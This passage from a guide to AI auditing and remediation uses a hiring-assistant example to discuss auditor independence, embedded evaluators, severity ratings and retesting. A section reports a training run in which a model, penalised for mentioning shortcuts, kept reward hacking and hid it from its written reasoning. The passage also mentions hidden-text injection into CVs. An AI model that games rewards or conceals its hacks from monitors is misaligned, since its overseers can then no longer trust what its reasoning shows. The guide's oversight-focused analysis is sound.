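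Internal audit reports to the board, a protection that red teams usually lack. Gomez and colleagues explain that the head of internal audit proposes an audit plan for the board to approve. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) also give the board the say over appointing and removing that person. The head of recruitment can therefore dispute a finding about the hiring assistant, but cannot remove the assistant from the plan or sack the auditor who examined it. Under the standards, auditors are also presumed unable to be objective about an activity they ran within the past 12 months.

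Reporting to the board protects internal auditors from managers, but not from the company. The same employer pays the auditors and the people they audit, the head of internal audit may want a management job one day, and a board that approved an AI assistant may not want to hear that it works badly. Where internal audit reports only to the chief executive, even the protection from managers is weak.

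Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing internal audit: the company's own employees, an outside provider, or an in-house head who brings in outside specialists. Full outsourcing raises the fewest doubts about independence but exposes sensitive information to more outsiders. The mixed arrangement lets the head decide which specialists see what. Their paper is about developers of the most capable models, who have more sensitive information to protect than an employer does. An employer has a different reason to choose the mixed arrangement, which is that its internal auditors may understand payroll well but know nothing about language models.

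A consultancy's independence depends almost entirely on its contract, and HireVue and Pymetrics both helped decide what their auditors examined. Unpaid researchers are the most independent in terms of payment and editing, but they have to work with whatever access the company allows and can face legal trouble. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivers advertisements, that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society critics. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends *safe harbours*, legal protections for people who test systems in good faith. An employer can provide a limited safe harbour by giving a researcher written permission to send invented CVs to the test copy and publish the results, provided the vendor agrees.

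Researchers also have incentives, since a dramatic failure makes a better paper than finding no problems. This bias works against the company, so it can usefully offset biases in the company's favor, but a board should still ask to see the data.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator. Of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, about half were randomly assigned to a new system, while the rest carried on as before.

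The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent technical agencies went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. The researchers called these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

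The engineers also measured pollution at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys). The engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, as one would expect if the auditors knew what result their customers needed.

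Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new terms applied. Poor equipment or training is therefore unlikely to explain the old results.

The plants in the new group then polluted less, and by the end their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below the other group's. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts, which is consistent with the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

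Because every plant in the new group received the whole package, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one change. Most of the effect may have come from random assignment, or from the auditors' fear of the engineers. An employer that copies only the fixed fee, which is the easiest part, has no good reason to expect the same result.

Red-teaming is also harder to check than a pollution or bias audit, because nobody can exactly repeat a red team's three weeks of improvisation. A second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney, and a second auditor can recount how many women reached the top tenth. Honest reports also had consequences in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant. New York's bias law has no pass mark, so better auditors might well produce more accurate numbers without leading any employer to change its software.

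Even so, the experiment was randomised, took place in a real market, and tested the arrangement that most companies now use for AI audits, in which the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. Under that arrangement, the reports were mostly wrong on the main question.

### Customers who choose, and auditors who sell

Studies of vehicle-emissions tests support the same conclusion as the evidence from Gujarat. Raji and colleagues cite research which found that car owners who could choose their own inspector chose lenient ones, and that testing stations competed by becoming more lenient. Owners were significantly less likely to return to a station that had failed their car. A station can therefore learn what its customers want without being bribed or even asked. Raji and colleagues cite similar patterns among credit-rating agencies, supply-chain auditors and accountants.

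The employer's choice of auditor could work the same way. If one firm compares median scores and another applies the recruiters' cut-off, the first will find a ratio of 1.0 in the earlier example and the second 0.6. The first firm would get more work, even if it honestly preferred medians.

Selling other services to the audited company adds to the problem. Private emissions-testing stations that had more opportunities to sell other services to car owners were more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standard. A 2014 study by Causholli and others found that financial audits were of lower quality when clients had shown they were willing to buy other services from the auditor in future, so the prospect of a sale may be enough to weaken an audit. Executive pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives at companies that also bought other services from them.

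The best-known case is Enron, the American energy company that paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Many people think Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 the US Congress created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

The evidence is mixed. One study found that opportunities to sell other services could lower the quality of legally required audits, but had no effect on the quality of independent experts' reports to companies facing takeover. In most of these studies, customers and firms also chose their own arrangements, so something else about lenient stations may explain part of the difference. The Gujarat result makes the simple explanation more believable.

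An AI red-teaming firm that also sells repairs has the opposite conflict, because it profits from a long and alarming list of findings. This is another reason the employer should hire different firms for testing and repairs.

### When the auditor knows the company too well

Long relationships also make auditors more lenient. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories, in which auditors were more lenient at those they had inspected before. Credit-rating teams that dealt directly with clients were less accurate than teams that did not.

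However, an auditor who has visited before knows where to look. In the first year with the hiring assistant, an auditor might spend a week discovering that the PDF converter exists. By the third year, the same person would start with two-column CVs. If an employer changes its auditor every year, each new auditor has to repeat that first week, and the vendor gets another chance to mislead someone who does not know the product. Studies of food inspectors found that frequent contact may improve inspectors' knowledge but can also make social pressure and even bribery more likely.

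Evidence is mixed on whether forcing auditors to rotate improves audits, as it should if familiarity does more harm than good. American law requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit to change periodically, though the audit firm may stay. One study found few benefits from these changes overall, but it did find that companies issued more restatements (corrections to published accounts) in the first two years after a new partner arrived. The new partners seem to have noticed mistakes that their predecessors had missed or accepted.

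This evidence supports changing the lead auditor every few years and keeping someone on the team who knows the system, but not changing the whole firm every year. The studies concern accounts and factories, which change slowly. When a vendor replaces its language model twice a year, some of the old auditor's knowledge becomes worthless anyway, so rotation may lose less useful knowledge in AI audits.

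A company can also undermine an audit by controlling what the auditor sees, even if nobody is paying the auditor to be lenient. Raji and colleagues describe a study of inspections of working conditions in which the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations. The study's author attributed this partly to managers screening the information and interviews before the inspectors received them. In the hiring example, the auditor should choose which recruiters to interview from the staff list, because the head of recruitment may suggest the two most careful ones.

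### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The EU has turned many of these lessons into law for the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, requires them to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks their services pose to society. Article 37 does not apply to the employer or its hiring assistant, but its terms could be used in almost any audit contract.

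An auditing organisation must have no conflict of interest with the platform or companies connected to it. The Act spells out three conditions:

- For 12 months before the audit, the auditor must not have sold them other services related to the matters under audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not have audited the same platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years.
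- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor must also have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence and a record of professional ethics. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, answer questions, and not obstruct or unduly influence the audit. The audit report must include a declaration of interests, the methods, the main findings and an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not examine something, the auditor must state this in the report and explain why.

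Article 42 requires the platform to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. The platform may remove confidential information and details that would create security risks, but it must send the complete version to the European Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. Both can therefore check whether the platform removed a finding because it was embarrassing rather than confidential.

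The Act is weakest on who chooses and pays the auditor, the point on which the Gujarat evidence is strongest. The platform pays for the audit, and nothing in Article 37 stops it from choosing the auditor. Raji and colleagues criticised this arrangement when the Act was still a proposal, but it remained in the final text. They would prefer a regulator or an accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay. Ten years is also a long time for an auditor to work for the same platform, given how supplier auditors behaved on a second visit.

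New York's rule on bias auditors doesn't limit how many years an auditor can audit the same employer, and it requires no waiting period between the audit and other work for that employer, before or after. An employer can add both restrictions to its contract with the auditor.

### Evaluators inside the AI developers

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the idea of *embedded evaluators*, assessors from outside organisations who work inside a developer for weeks or months. They hoped this would solve the access problem, but it makes nearly every other part of independence harder to maintain, because the assessors sit in the company's office, use its laptops and eat lunch with the people whose work they are examining.

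On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, meaning that no developer owns or governs them, gives them other significant business, or pays them according to their findings. Each developer should embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. The evaluators should disclose their methods and terms, speak to the board unfiltered, and publish with only limited redactions. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Their access should match that of the company's own highly privileged staff.

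Some signatories work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, such as METR and the research lab Transluce, so they would gain from better access and safer funding. But most of the conditions follow what accountants and factory inspectors learned from hard experience. The letter's two gaps are that it leaves each developer free to choose its evaluators and sets no limit on how long they stay.

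Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators that hold shares in the company they evaluate. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the main terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions in a few preset categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified.

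OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their terms differ. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI provides Transluce with computing power, equipment and desks but no money, and approves the staff.

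| | The Forum's minimum | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged staff, except for outsiders' sensitive data | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, tests and records; Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides |
| Talking to staff | Candid and one to one | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | For Apollo Research, freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
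| What the company may remove | Only what protects a few critical interests, and only for a limited time | A few preset categories, by Anthropic's account; any non-public information, by METR's account of its November reports | Confidential or non-public information; Transluce may publish nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| What the assessor may say about removals | The letter asks for openness about terms and access | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affected the conclusions |

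METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to avoid helping competing developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

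For this report, METR describes a right to redact "any non-public information". This is much wider than the preset categories in Anthropic's October announcement, though the two may refer to different agreements. Under the wider right, readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check most of its reasoning.

The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. That disagreement would have given a company with the power to block reports a reason to block this one.

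Before METR moved in, Gyges (2026) had answered "No" to the question *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and adds that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

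The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. The social ties also matter, given the evidence on familiarity, yet few people understand these models well enough to assess them, and most of those people know each other. For the hiring assistant, by contrast, an employer can find a competent statistician who has never met anyone in its recruitment department.

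Critics of OpenAI's programme focus on how much access assessors get. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

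The interview rule resembles the screening that weakened PricewaterhouseCoopers' factory inspections, and it could discourage the employees with the most to tell from speaking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction that lets Apollo Research publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal. This right is quite valuable because readers would learn something from repeated refusals.

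Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good choices but thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence of mind, but work done mainly to help a company improve its product should count as part of that company's own quality checks, even when skilled outsiders do it.

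Companies also ask for time to fix problems before findings are published. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such a delay, according to the summary in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Whether a delay is reasonable depends on the finding. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines as reproducible flaws that malicious people could soon exploit and that a feasible technical fix would remove. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. By that test, the hiring vendor could fairly ask for a few weeks to block a hidden-text trick before applicants read about it. It could not justify delaying a finding that the assistant marks people down for career gaps, because attackers can't use that information and applicants lose out in the meantime.

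An employer has little need for evaluators based in its office, but it can adopt several of their terms at almost no cost. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers cannot hide the removed parts from the people who oversee the company.

### Choosing an assessor for the hiring assistant

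Suppose the employer can afford 12 days of outside work a year. Some of those days must go to the yearly bias audit, because New York's law does not allow the employer's own staff to carry it out. Letting the vendor arrange the audit would save money, but the vendor would then choose who examines its product. The employer should hire its own auditor for, say, four days, and have the same person answer question 1 of the scope statement at the cut-off that recruiters actually use.

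If the law left the choice open, the money would do more good spent on independent red-teaming. Anyone with the records can recount selection rates, so a dishonest or careless auditor runs some risk of exposure. A red-teamer who makes a half-hearted effort for a week and reports no weaknesses is much harder to catch. The employer should therefore spend seven of the remaining days on an outside red-teamer who sells nothing else to the employer or the vendor. To check the red-teamer's effort, the employer can have someone plant three known flaws in the test copy. If the red-teamer misses all three, the employer has little reason to trust the other results.

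The employer's own staff can handle the tests of career gaps and the monthly review, as long as they do not work in recruitment or run the assistant. The twelfth paid day is for a second outsider to repeat a random part of everyone's work, as in the Gujarat backchecks. All the assessors should know beforehand that some of their work will be repeated, but not which part. A director with no responsibility for recruitment should choose the assessors, approve their fixed fees and receive every report at the same time as the head of recruitment.

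With 120 days, the employer can also change how it selects its assessors. Internal audit could list four competent audit firms, and the board's audit committee could choose one by lot for a three-year term at a fixed fee. Drawing lots removes most of the reward for a lenient reputation, though the employer still decides who is on the list. The contract should include the 12-month bans on other work from Article 37. When the term ends, a new lead auditor takes over, and one member of the old team stays for the first few months to explain the system.

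A separate firm should do the red-teaming, and a third firm should repeat about a fifth of the auditors' checks. The employer could offer a bonus for accuracy, measured against those repeats, but never for a good or bad result. The assessors should choose which staff to interview and list in the report any access they were refused. The vendor should get two weeks to correct factual errors, and longer only for flaws that applicants could exploit. After that, the employer should publish the conclusions, the scope and the terms on which the assessors worked.

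Even with this larger budget, the employer still pays for the judgement on its own system. To get closer to the Gujarat arrangement, it would need to pool money with other companies. Thirty employers that use the same assistant could each put the price of four days' work into a common fund, enough for 120 days of testing on the shared product. A body that none of them controls, perhaps a university, could assign the assessors at random. Each employer would still have to count the outcomes at its own cut-off.

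## Turning findings into fixes

Suppose the employer tests the hiring assistant in January 2027. For the question on career gaps, the testers write 200 CVs and make a copy of each that differs only in one line, which says the candidate spent a year of their last job on parental leave. In 12 of the 200 pairs, the copy ranks more than ten places lower than the original in a list of 1,000. Applicants gain nothing from this finding until somebody changes the assistant or how recruiters use it.

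*Remediation* means removing the cause of a finding or reducing its harm. Majumdar and colleagues want companies to track each problem, rank it by risk, apply a fix, and check that the fix causes no new problems. They argue that red-teaming without these steps is only for show.

### Reproducing the finding

A second tester should first repeat the 12 pairs from the log, to rule out a mistake in the set-up. The testers should also count the copies that moved up, because some CVs will change rank at random between runs. If 11 copies had risen by more than ten places, the 12 falls would look like noise. If none had, and large moves were equally likely in both directions, the chance of all 12 being downward would be 1 in 4,096.

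If only eight of the 12 fail again, the testers should record that rather than delete the other four. The assistant normally ranks each application once, so a fault that appears two times in three can still keep someone from getting an interview.

### Rating the severity

A severity rating tells the employer what to fix first. It should take account of how bad the harm is, how likely it is, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose that 2,000 of the 40,000 yearly applicants mention parental leave, and that the testers have two other findings to compare:

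| | Parental leave lowers the ranking | Hidden text lifts a weak CV into the top tenth | The assistant misspells job titles in its summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A lost chance of a job, and possibly unlawful discrimination | A wasted interview, and a better candidate pushed down | A moment's confusion |
| Likelihood | 6% of the pairs | One weak CV in 50 | About one summary in ten |
| Reach | About 120 applicants a year | Few people so far, but more if someone publishes the trick | Every recruiter |
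| Can anyone undo it? | Rarely, because neither the applicant nor the recruiter notices | Partly, because a recruiter who reads the CV may reject it | Yes, at once |
| Rating | High | Medium | Low |

The figure of 120 assumes that the invented CVs resemble real ones. Not all of these people would lose an interview, since a fall from 600th to 640th place makes no difference when recruiters read only the top hundred. The employer can decide that the finding is urgent before refining the estimate.

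It is safer to let the harm set a minimum rating and use other factors, such as likelihood, to raise it. A common shortcut is to score harm and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them. In emergency triage, this would give a fatal error that almost never happens a score of 5 × 1, the same as a trivial one that happens every day.

The testers should propose the severity rating before anyone estimates the cost of a fix. Otherwise, a problem that is expensive to fix may look less serious. If the head of recruitment disagrees with the rating, the record should contain both ratings and the reasons for each.

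### Why software scores fit AI failures poorly

Security teams already have a rating scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. It measures how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much this damages a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Anyone can try the hidden-text trick over the internet, without an account or another person's help. It would score 5.3, or medium, in CVSS version 3.1 if the testers treat it as a minor loss of integrity.

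The parental-leave finding would probably score 0 under CVSS because it leaks no data, lets nobody tamper with the system and doesn't interrupt the service. A flaw with none of these effects scores 0 however many people it harms. A tester could argue that a biased ranking lacks integrity, but CVSS also rates how hard an attack is, and there is no attacker here because the harmed applicants are using the system as the employer intended.

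CVSS also suits flaws that are either present or absent in a given version of a program. But the assistant's fault appears in 6% of pairs, and that rate could change with the wording of the CV or the type of job. The same tendency in the language model might be harmless in the program that drafts the employer's job adverts. CVSS lets users adjust a score for their own circumstances, but the adjustments are limited to the same three kinds of damage. The employer can therefore keep CVSS for security flaws, such as a leak of applicants' data, and use its own scale for the rest.

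### An owner and two deadlines

Each finding needs one named owner with the power to act on it. For the parental leave finding, this should be the head of recruitment, who cannot edit the software but can pause it or tell recruiters to read more applications. An IT manager could press the vendor for a fix but could do little for applicants in the meantime.

The owner should have one deadline for limiting the harm and a later one for removing the cause. For a high-severity finding, the employer might allow three working days for a temporary safeguard and 30 days for a fix. These deadlines are a matter of judgement, but the employer should set them before testing begins, when nobody yet knows whose product will miss them.

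### Finding the cause

The testers can look for the cause by checking one part of the system at a time. They start with the PDF converter's output and find the line about parental leave intact. The vendor then finds that the raw scores already differ before its ranking code runs. Finally, the vendor removes its instructions to the language model one by one, and the gap disappears when it deletes a sentence that asks the model to reward "continuous experience".

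So the vendor's instructions cause all or much of the gap. If the gap had remained after the vendor deleted all its instructions, the likely cause would have been the model's training, which only the model's developer can change.

Someone at the vendor probably wrote that sentence for a sensible reason, perhaps because a customer complained about candidates who changed jobs every few months. Majumdar and colleagues recommend discussing such assumptions without blame. This is kind and also practical, because the writer may know which other products contain the sentence.

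### Choosing a fix

The employer and the vendor could act at five levels:

| What changes | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer retrains it to ignore parental leave | Could help every product built on the model | Slow, out of the employer's hands, and may change other behaviour |
| The surrounding software | The vendor rewrites its instructions or deletes mentions of leave | Quick and cheap | May work only for wordings that the vendor thought of |
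| The human procedure | Recruiters read down to 150th place instead of 100th | Needs no help from the vendor | Depends on busy people doing it every time |
| The permitted use | The assistant only checks for required licences and no longer ranks anyone | Removes a whole class of errors | Loses most of the benefit |
| Whether to use it at all | The employer withdraws the assistant | Stops all the harm that it causes | Recruiters must read everything, and they may be biased too |

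Reading further down the list is a good temporary safeguard. If the largest fall in the tests was 45 places, reading to 150th would have caught every copy whose original was in the top hundred, however the CV described parental leave. Recruiters would read another 5% of applications, or 2,000 a year, which would take 100 hours at three minutes each. But some real applicants might fall further than any CV in the tests, and a recruiter in a hurry might still stop at the hundredth name.

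Withdrawing the assistant would cost the employer only about one full-time salary, because recruiters would spend 2,000 hours reading all 40,000 applications instead of 200 hours reading the top tenth. A hospital whose triage software sometimes misses heart attacks would gain more from withdrawal, provided that its nurses do better than the software. The employer should also check whether its recruiters do better than the assistant, by giving them some of the same pairs of CVs without telling them which line matters.

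### Retesting on old and new cases

The vendor chooses the quickest fix, which is to keep the sentence about continuous experience but add an exception for "maternity, paternity and parental leave". A *retest* repeats the test after a fix, on the original cases and on new ones. Only one of the original 200 copies now ranks more than ten places lower, and the vendor asks the employer to close the finding.

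The testers then try 200 new pairs that the vendor has never seen, with different jobs, candidates and ways of describing parental leave. Nine of the new copies fail:

| Test | Failures | Rate | Applicants affected per year, if 2,000 mention parental leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, before the fix | 12 of 200 | 6% | 120 |
| Original pairs, after the fix | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 10 |
| New pairs, after the fix | 9 of 200 | 4.5% | 90 |

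If old and new pairs were equally likely to fail after the fix, the failures would split at least as unevenly as one and nine only about 2% of the time. The fix therefore seems to work better on the CVs the vendor used to develop it. The nine new pairs that failed might contain phrases such as "a year at home with my daughter", which the exception does not mention.

The fall from 12 failures to nine is not good evidence of progress either. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +6, so the fix may have helped new applicants considerably or not at all. The employer has not shown that the fix generalises, and the finding stays open.

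If the vendor has kept the old version, the testers can make a better comparison by running the new pairs through that as well. If the old version fails on ten of them, the fix has achieved almost nothing beyond the original cases. If it fails on 30, the new pairs are harder, and the fix has removed most of the problem, but not all of it.

The vendor tries again, this time deleting the sentence about continuous experience. The nine failures are useful for finding out what went wrong, but the next retest needs fresh pairs because the vendor has already studied these. If 300 fresh pairs produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1%, or 20 applicants a year.

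The testers should also repeat the rest of the January tests, because without the deleted sentence the assistant might start to overlook gaps that matter, such as a nurse's lapsed registration.

The record should state how many fixes the vendor tried. If a useless fix has a 5% chance of passing a retest by luck, a vendor that tries ten useless fixes has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one pass. Someone other than the finding's owner should decide when to close it, because the owner has a deadline to meet.

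### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

A fix can remove the signs of a problem without removing the problem. Google found an example while developing its Gemini 4 Argon model. A model trained with rewards for high scores may learn shortcuts that earn the score without doing the task, such as writing code that detects a test and prints the expected answer. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and people can read it to check whether the model is planning a shortcut.

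*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, so the penalty would have looked like a success to anyone who judged it by those words.

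Signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to about 46.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, so that training no longer put direct pressure on it. The model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It is weaker evidence about the hacking itself, which might have increased without the penalty.

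Few employers train models, but a vendor could make a similar mistake with a single instruction, such as telling the hiring assistant never to mention parental leave when explaining a score. Recruiters would stop seeing worrying remarks, but the ranking might not change, and the employer would have lost its best clue that parental leave might be affecting scores. A retest should therefore measure the ranking rather than the explanation.

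### Who may accept a risk

Suppose two of 300 new pairs still fail after the second fix, and the vendor cannot improve on this. With 2,000 applicants mentioning parental leave, that failure rate would affect about 13 people a year. Majumdar and colleagues say that organisations do not have to address every risk a red team identifies. If the employer decides to tolerate this risk, it needs a *risk acceptance*, a recorded decision by a named person to leave a finding unfixed.

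The difficulty is that the person who signs will not be among the 13. A company that accepts the risk of losing its own money bears the loss, but here applicants bear it, and nobody has asked them. This is a reason to require a more senior signature for harm to outsiders than for a similar loss to the company. The employer might use these limits:

| Severity | Who may accept the risk | Longest period |
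|---|---|---|
| Low | The manager responsible for the system | 12 months |
| Medium | A senior manager outside the department, after hearing from the risk staff | 6 months |
| High | The chief executive, who must inform the board | 90 days, with a tested safeguard in place |
| Critical, such as a likely death or a clear breach of the law | Nobody | The employer stops the use in question |

The head of recruitment should not be able to accept a high risk alone, because that person also benefits from the time the assistant saves. Lawyers should review the finding first, since accepting the risk does not make unlawful discrimination lawful. Harming even 13 people may be unacceptable if the employer could easily avoid it.

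The record of a risk acceptance should state who could be harmed and how many, why the employer is not fixing the problem, what it is doing instead, and when the acceptance ends. Like an audit conclusion, the acceptance should lapse early if its conditions change, for instance when the vendor replaces the language model. A request to renew should go to someone more senior than the last signatory, or a 90-day exception can last for years unnoticed.

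Internal audit can object to a decision to accept a risk, but it should not make that decision itself. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' global standards, a head of internal audit who thinks managers have accepted too much risk must discuss it with senior management and, if that fails, take it to the board.

### Which findings should block a release

A company should also decide before testing which results will stop a launch. For the hiring assistant, any of the following should be enough:

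- Lawyers conclude that using the assistant would probably break the law.
- A high-severity finding has no fix that has passed a retest on new cases, and no tested safeguard.
- Nobody can switch the assistant off or return to an earlier version.
- The testers could not answer one of the questions in the scope statement.

The last rule matters because people can easily mistake a missing result for a good one. If the vendor's test copy breaks down halfway through the manipulation test, the employer knows little about manipulation, so the launch should wait until the testers have finished.

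Someone outside the launch team should have the power to block a launch. The chief executive may overrule that person only by signing a risk acceptance, and may not do so for a critical finding. Under these rules, the parental-leave finding would have blocked a launch after the vendor's first fix, unless the employer had tested the plan to read down to 150th place.

The same rules should apply to new versions of a system that is already in use. Companies may find this harder, because withdrawing a product disrupts people's work and amounts to admitting a mistake. But the harm to 120 applicants a year is the same whether the employer already uses the assistant or is about to launch it.

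### When the vendor controls the system

The contract with the vendor should give the employer the right to:

- receive notice before the vendor changes the model or its instructions, and return to the previous version if the new one fails
- get a reply to a flaw report within, say, five working days, and a fix within a period that depends on severity
- retest with cases that the vendor has not seen
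- suspend the assistant without paying for it while a high-severity finding remains open, and end the contract if the vendor misses the deadline
- share the finding with regulators, the model's developer and other customers.

The vendor has a similar problem with the company that developed the language model, though the EU's high-risk rules will give it some help once they apply. Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. A breach can bring a fine.

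The Act also helps an employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool and so becomes the provider. The chatbot's original provider must disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. An employer should therefore read the chatbot's terms before using it to rank anyone.

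With or without such rights, the employer should tell the vendor what it has found. An engineer can't act on a general complaint such as "Your product is biased against parents", so the report should include the part of the test log the vendor needs to repeat the test and describe the likely harm. Any CVs in the report should be invented.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind the reporting of software flaws. It proposes standard report forms, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a shared system that passes each report to everyone the flaw may affect. The proposal concerns general-purpose AI, but the hiring example shows why a shared system matters to ordinary companies. If 30 employers use the same assistant and one of them reports the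 problem privately, the vendor may fix that customer's copy and leave the other 29 with the old instructions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that legal protection for auditors depend on their following established good practice, and that it not leave injured people with nobody to sue. An employer that publishes a working attack the day after discovering it would have a weak claim to this protection.

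### Corrective action under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will make parts of this process legal duties. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with reason to consider that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. The Act doesn't specify a number of days. If the system also poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem. It must also inform the authorities and any notified body that certified the system.

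"Reason to consider" is a fairly low threshold. A vendor that receives 200 pairs of CVs and a clear account of 12 failures would struggle to argue that it had no reason to look further. A vendor may therefore have to act on a well-documented flaw report even if the contract doesn't require it.

As the deployer, the employer also has duties under Article 26. If it has reason to think that normal use of the assistant poses such a risk, it must inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. For such findings, EU law would leave the employer less freedom to accept a risk than the table above suggests.

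### Monitoring a system in use

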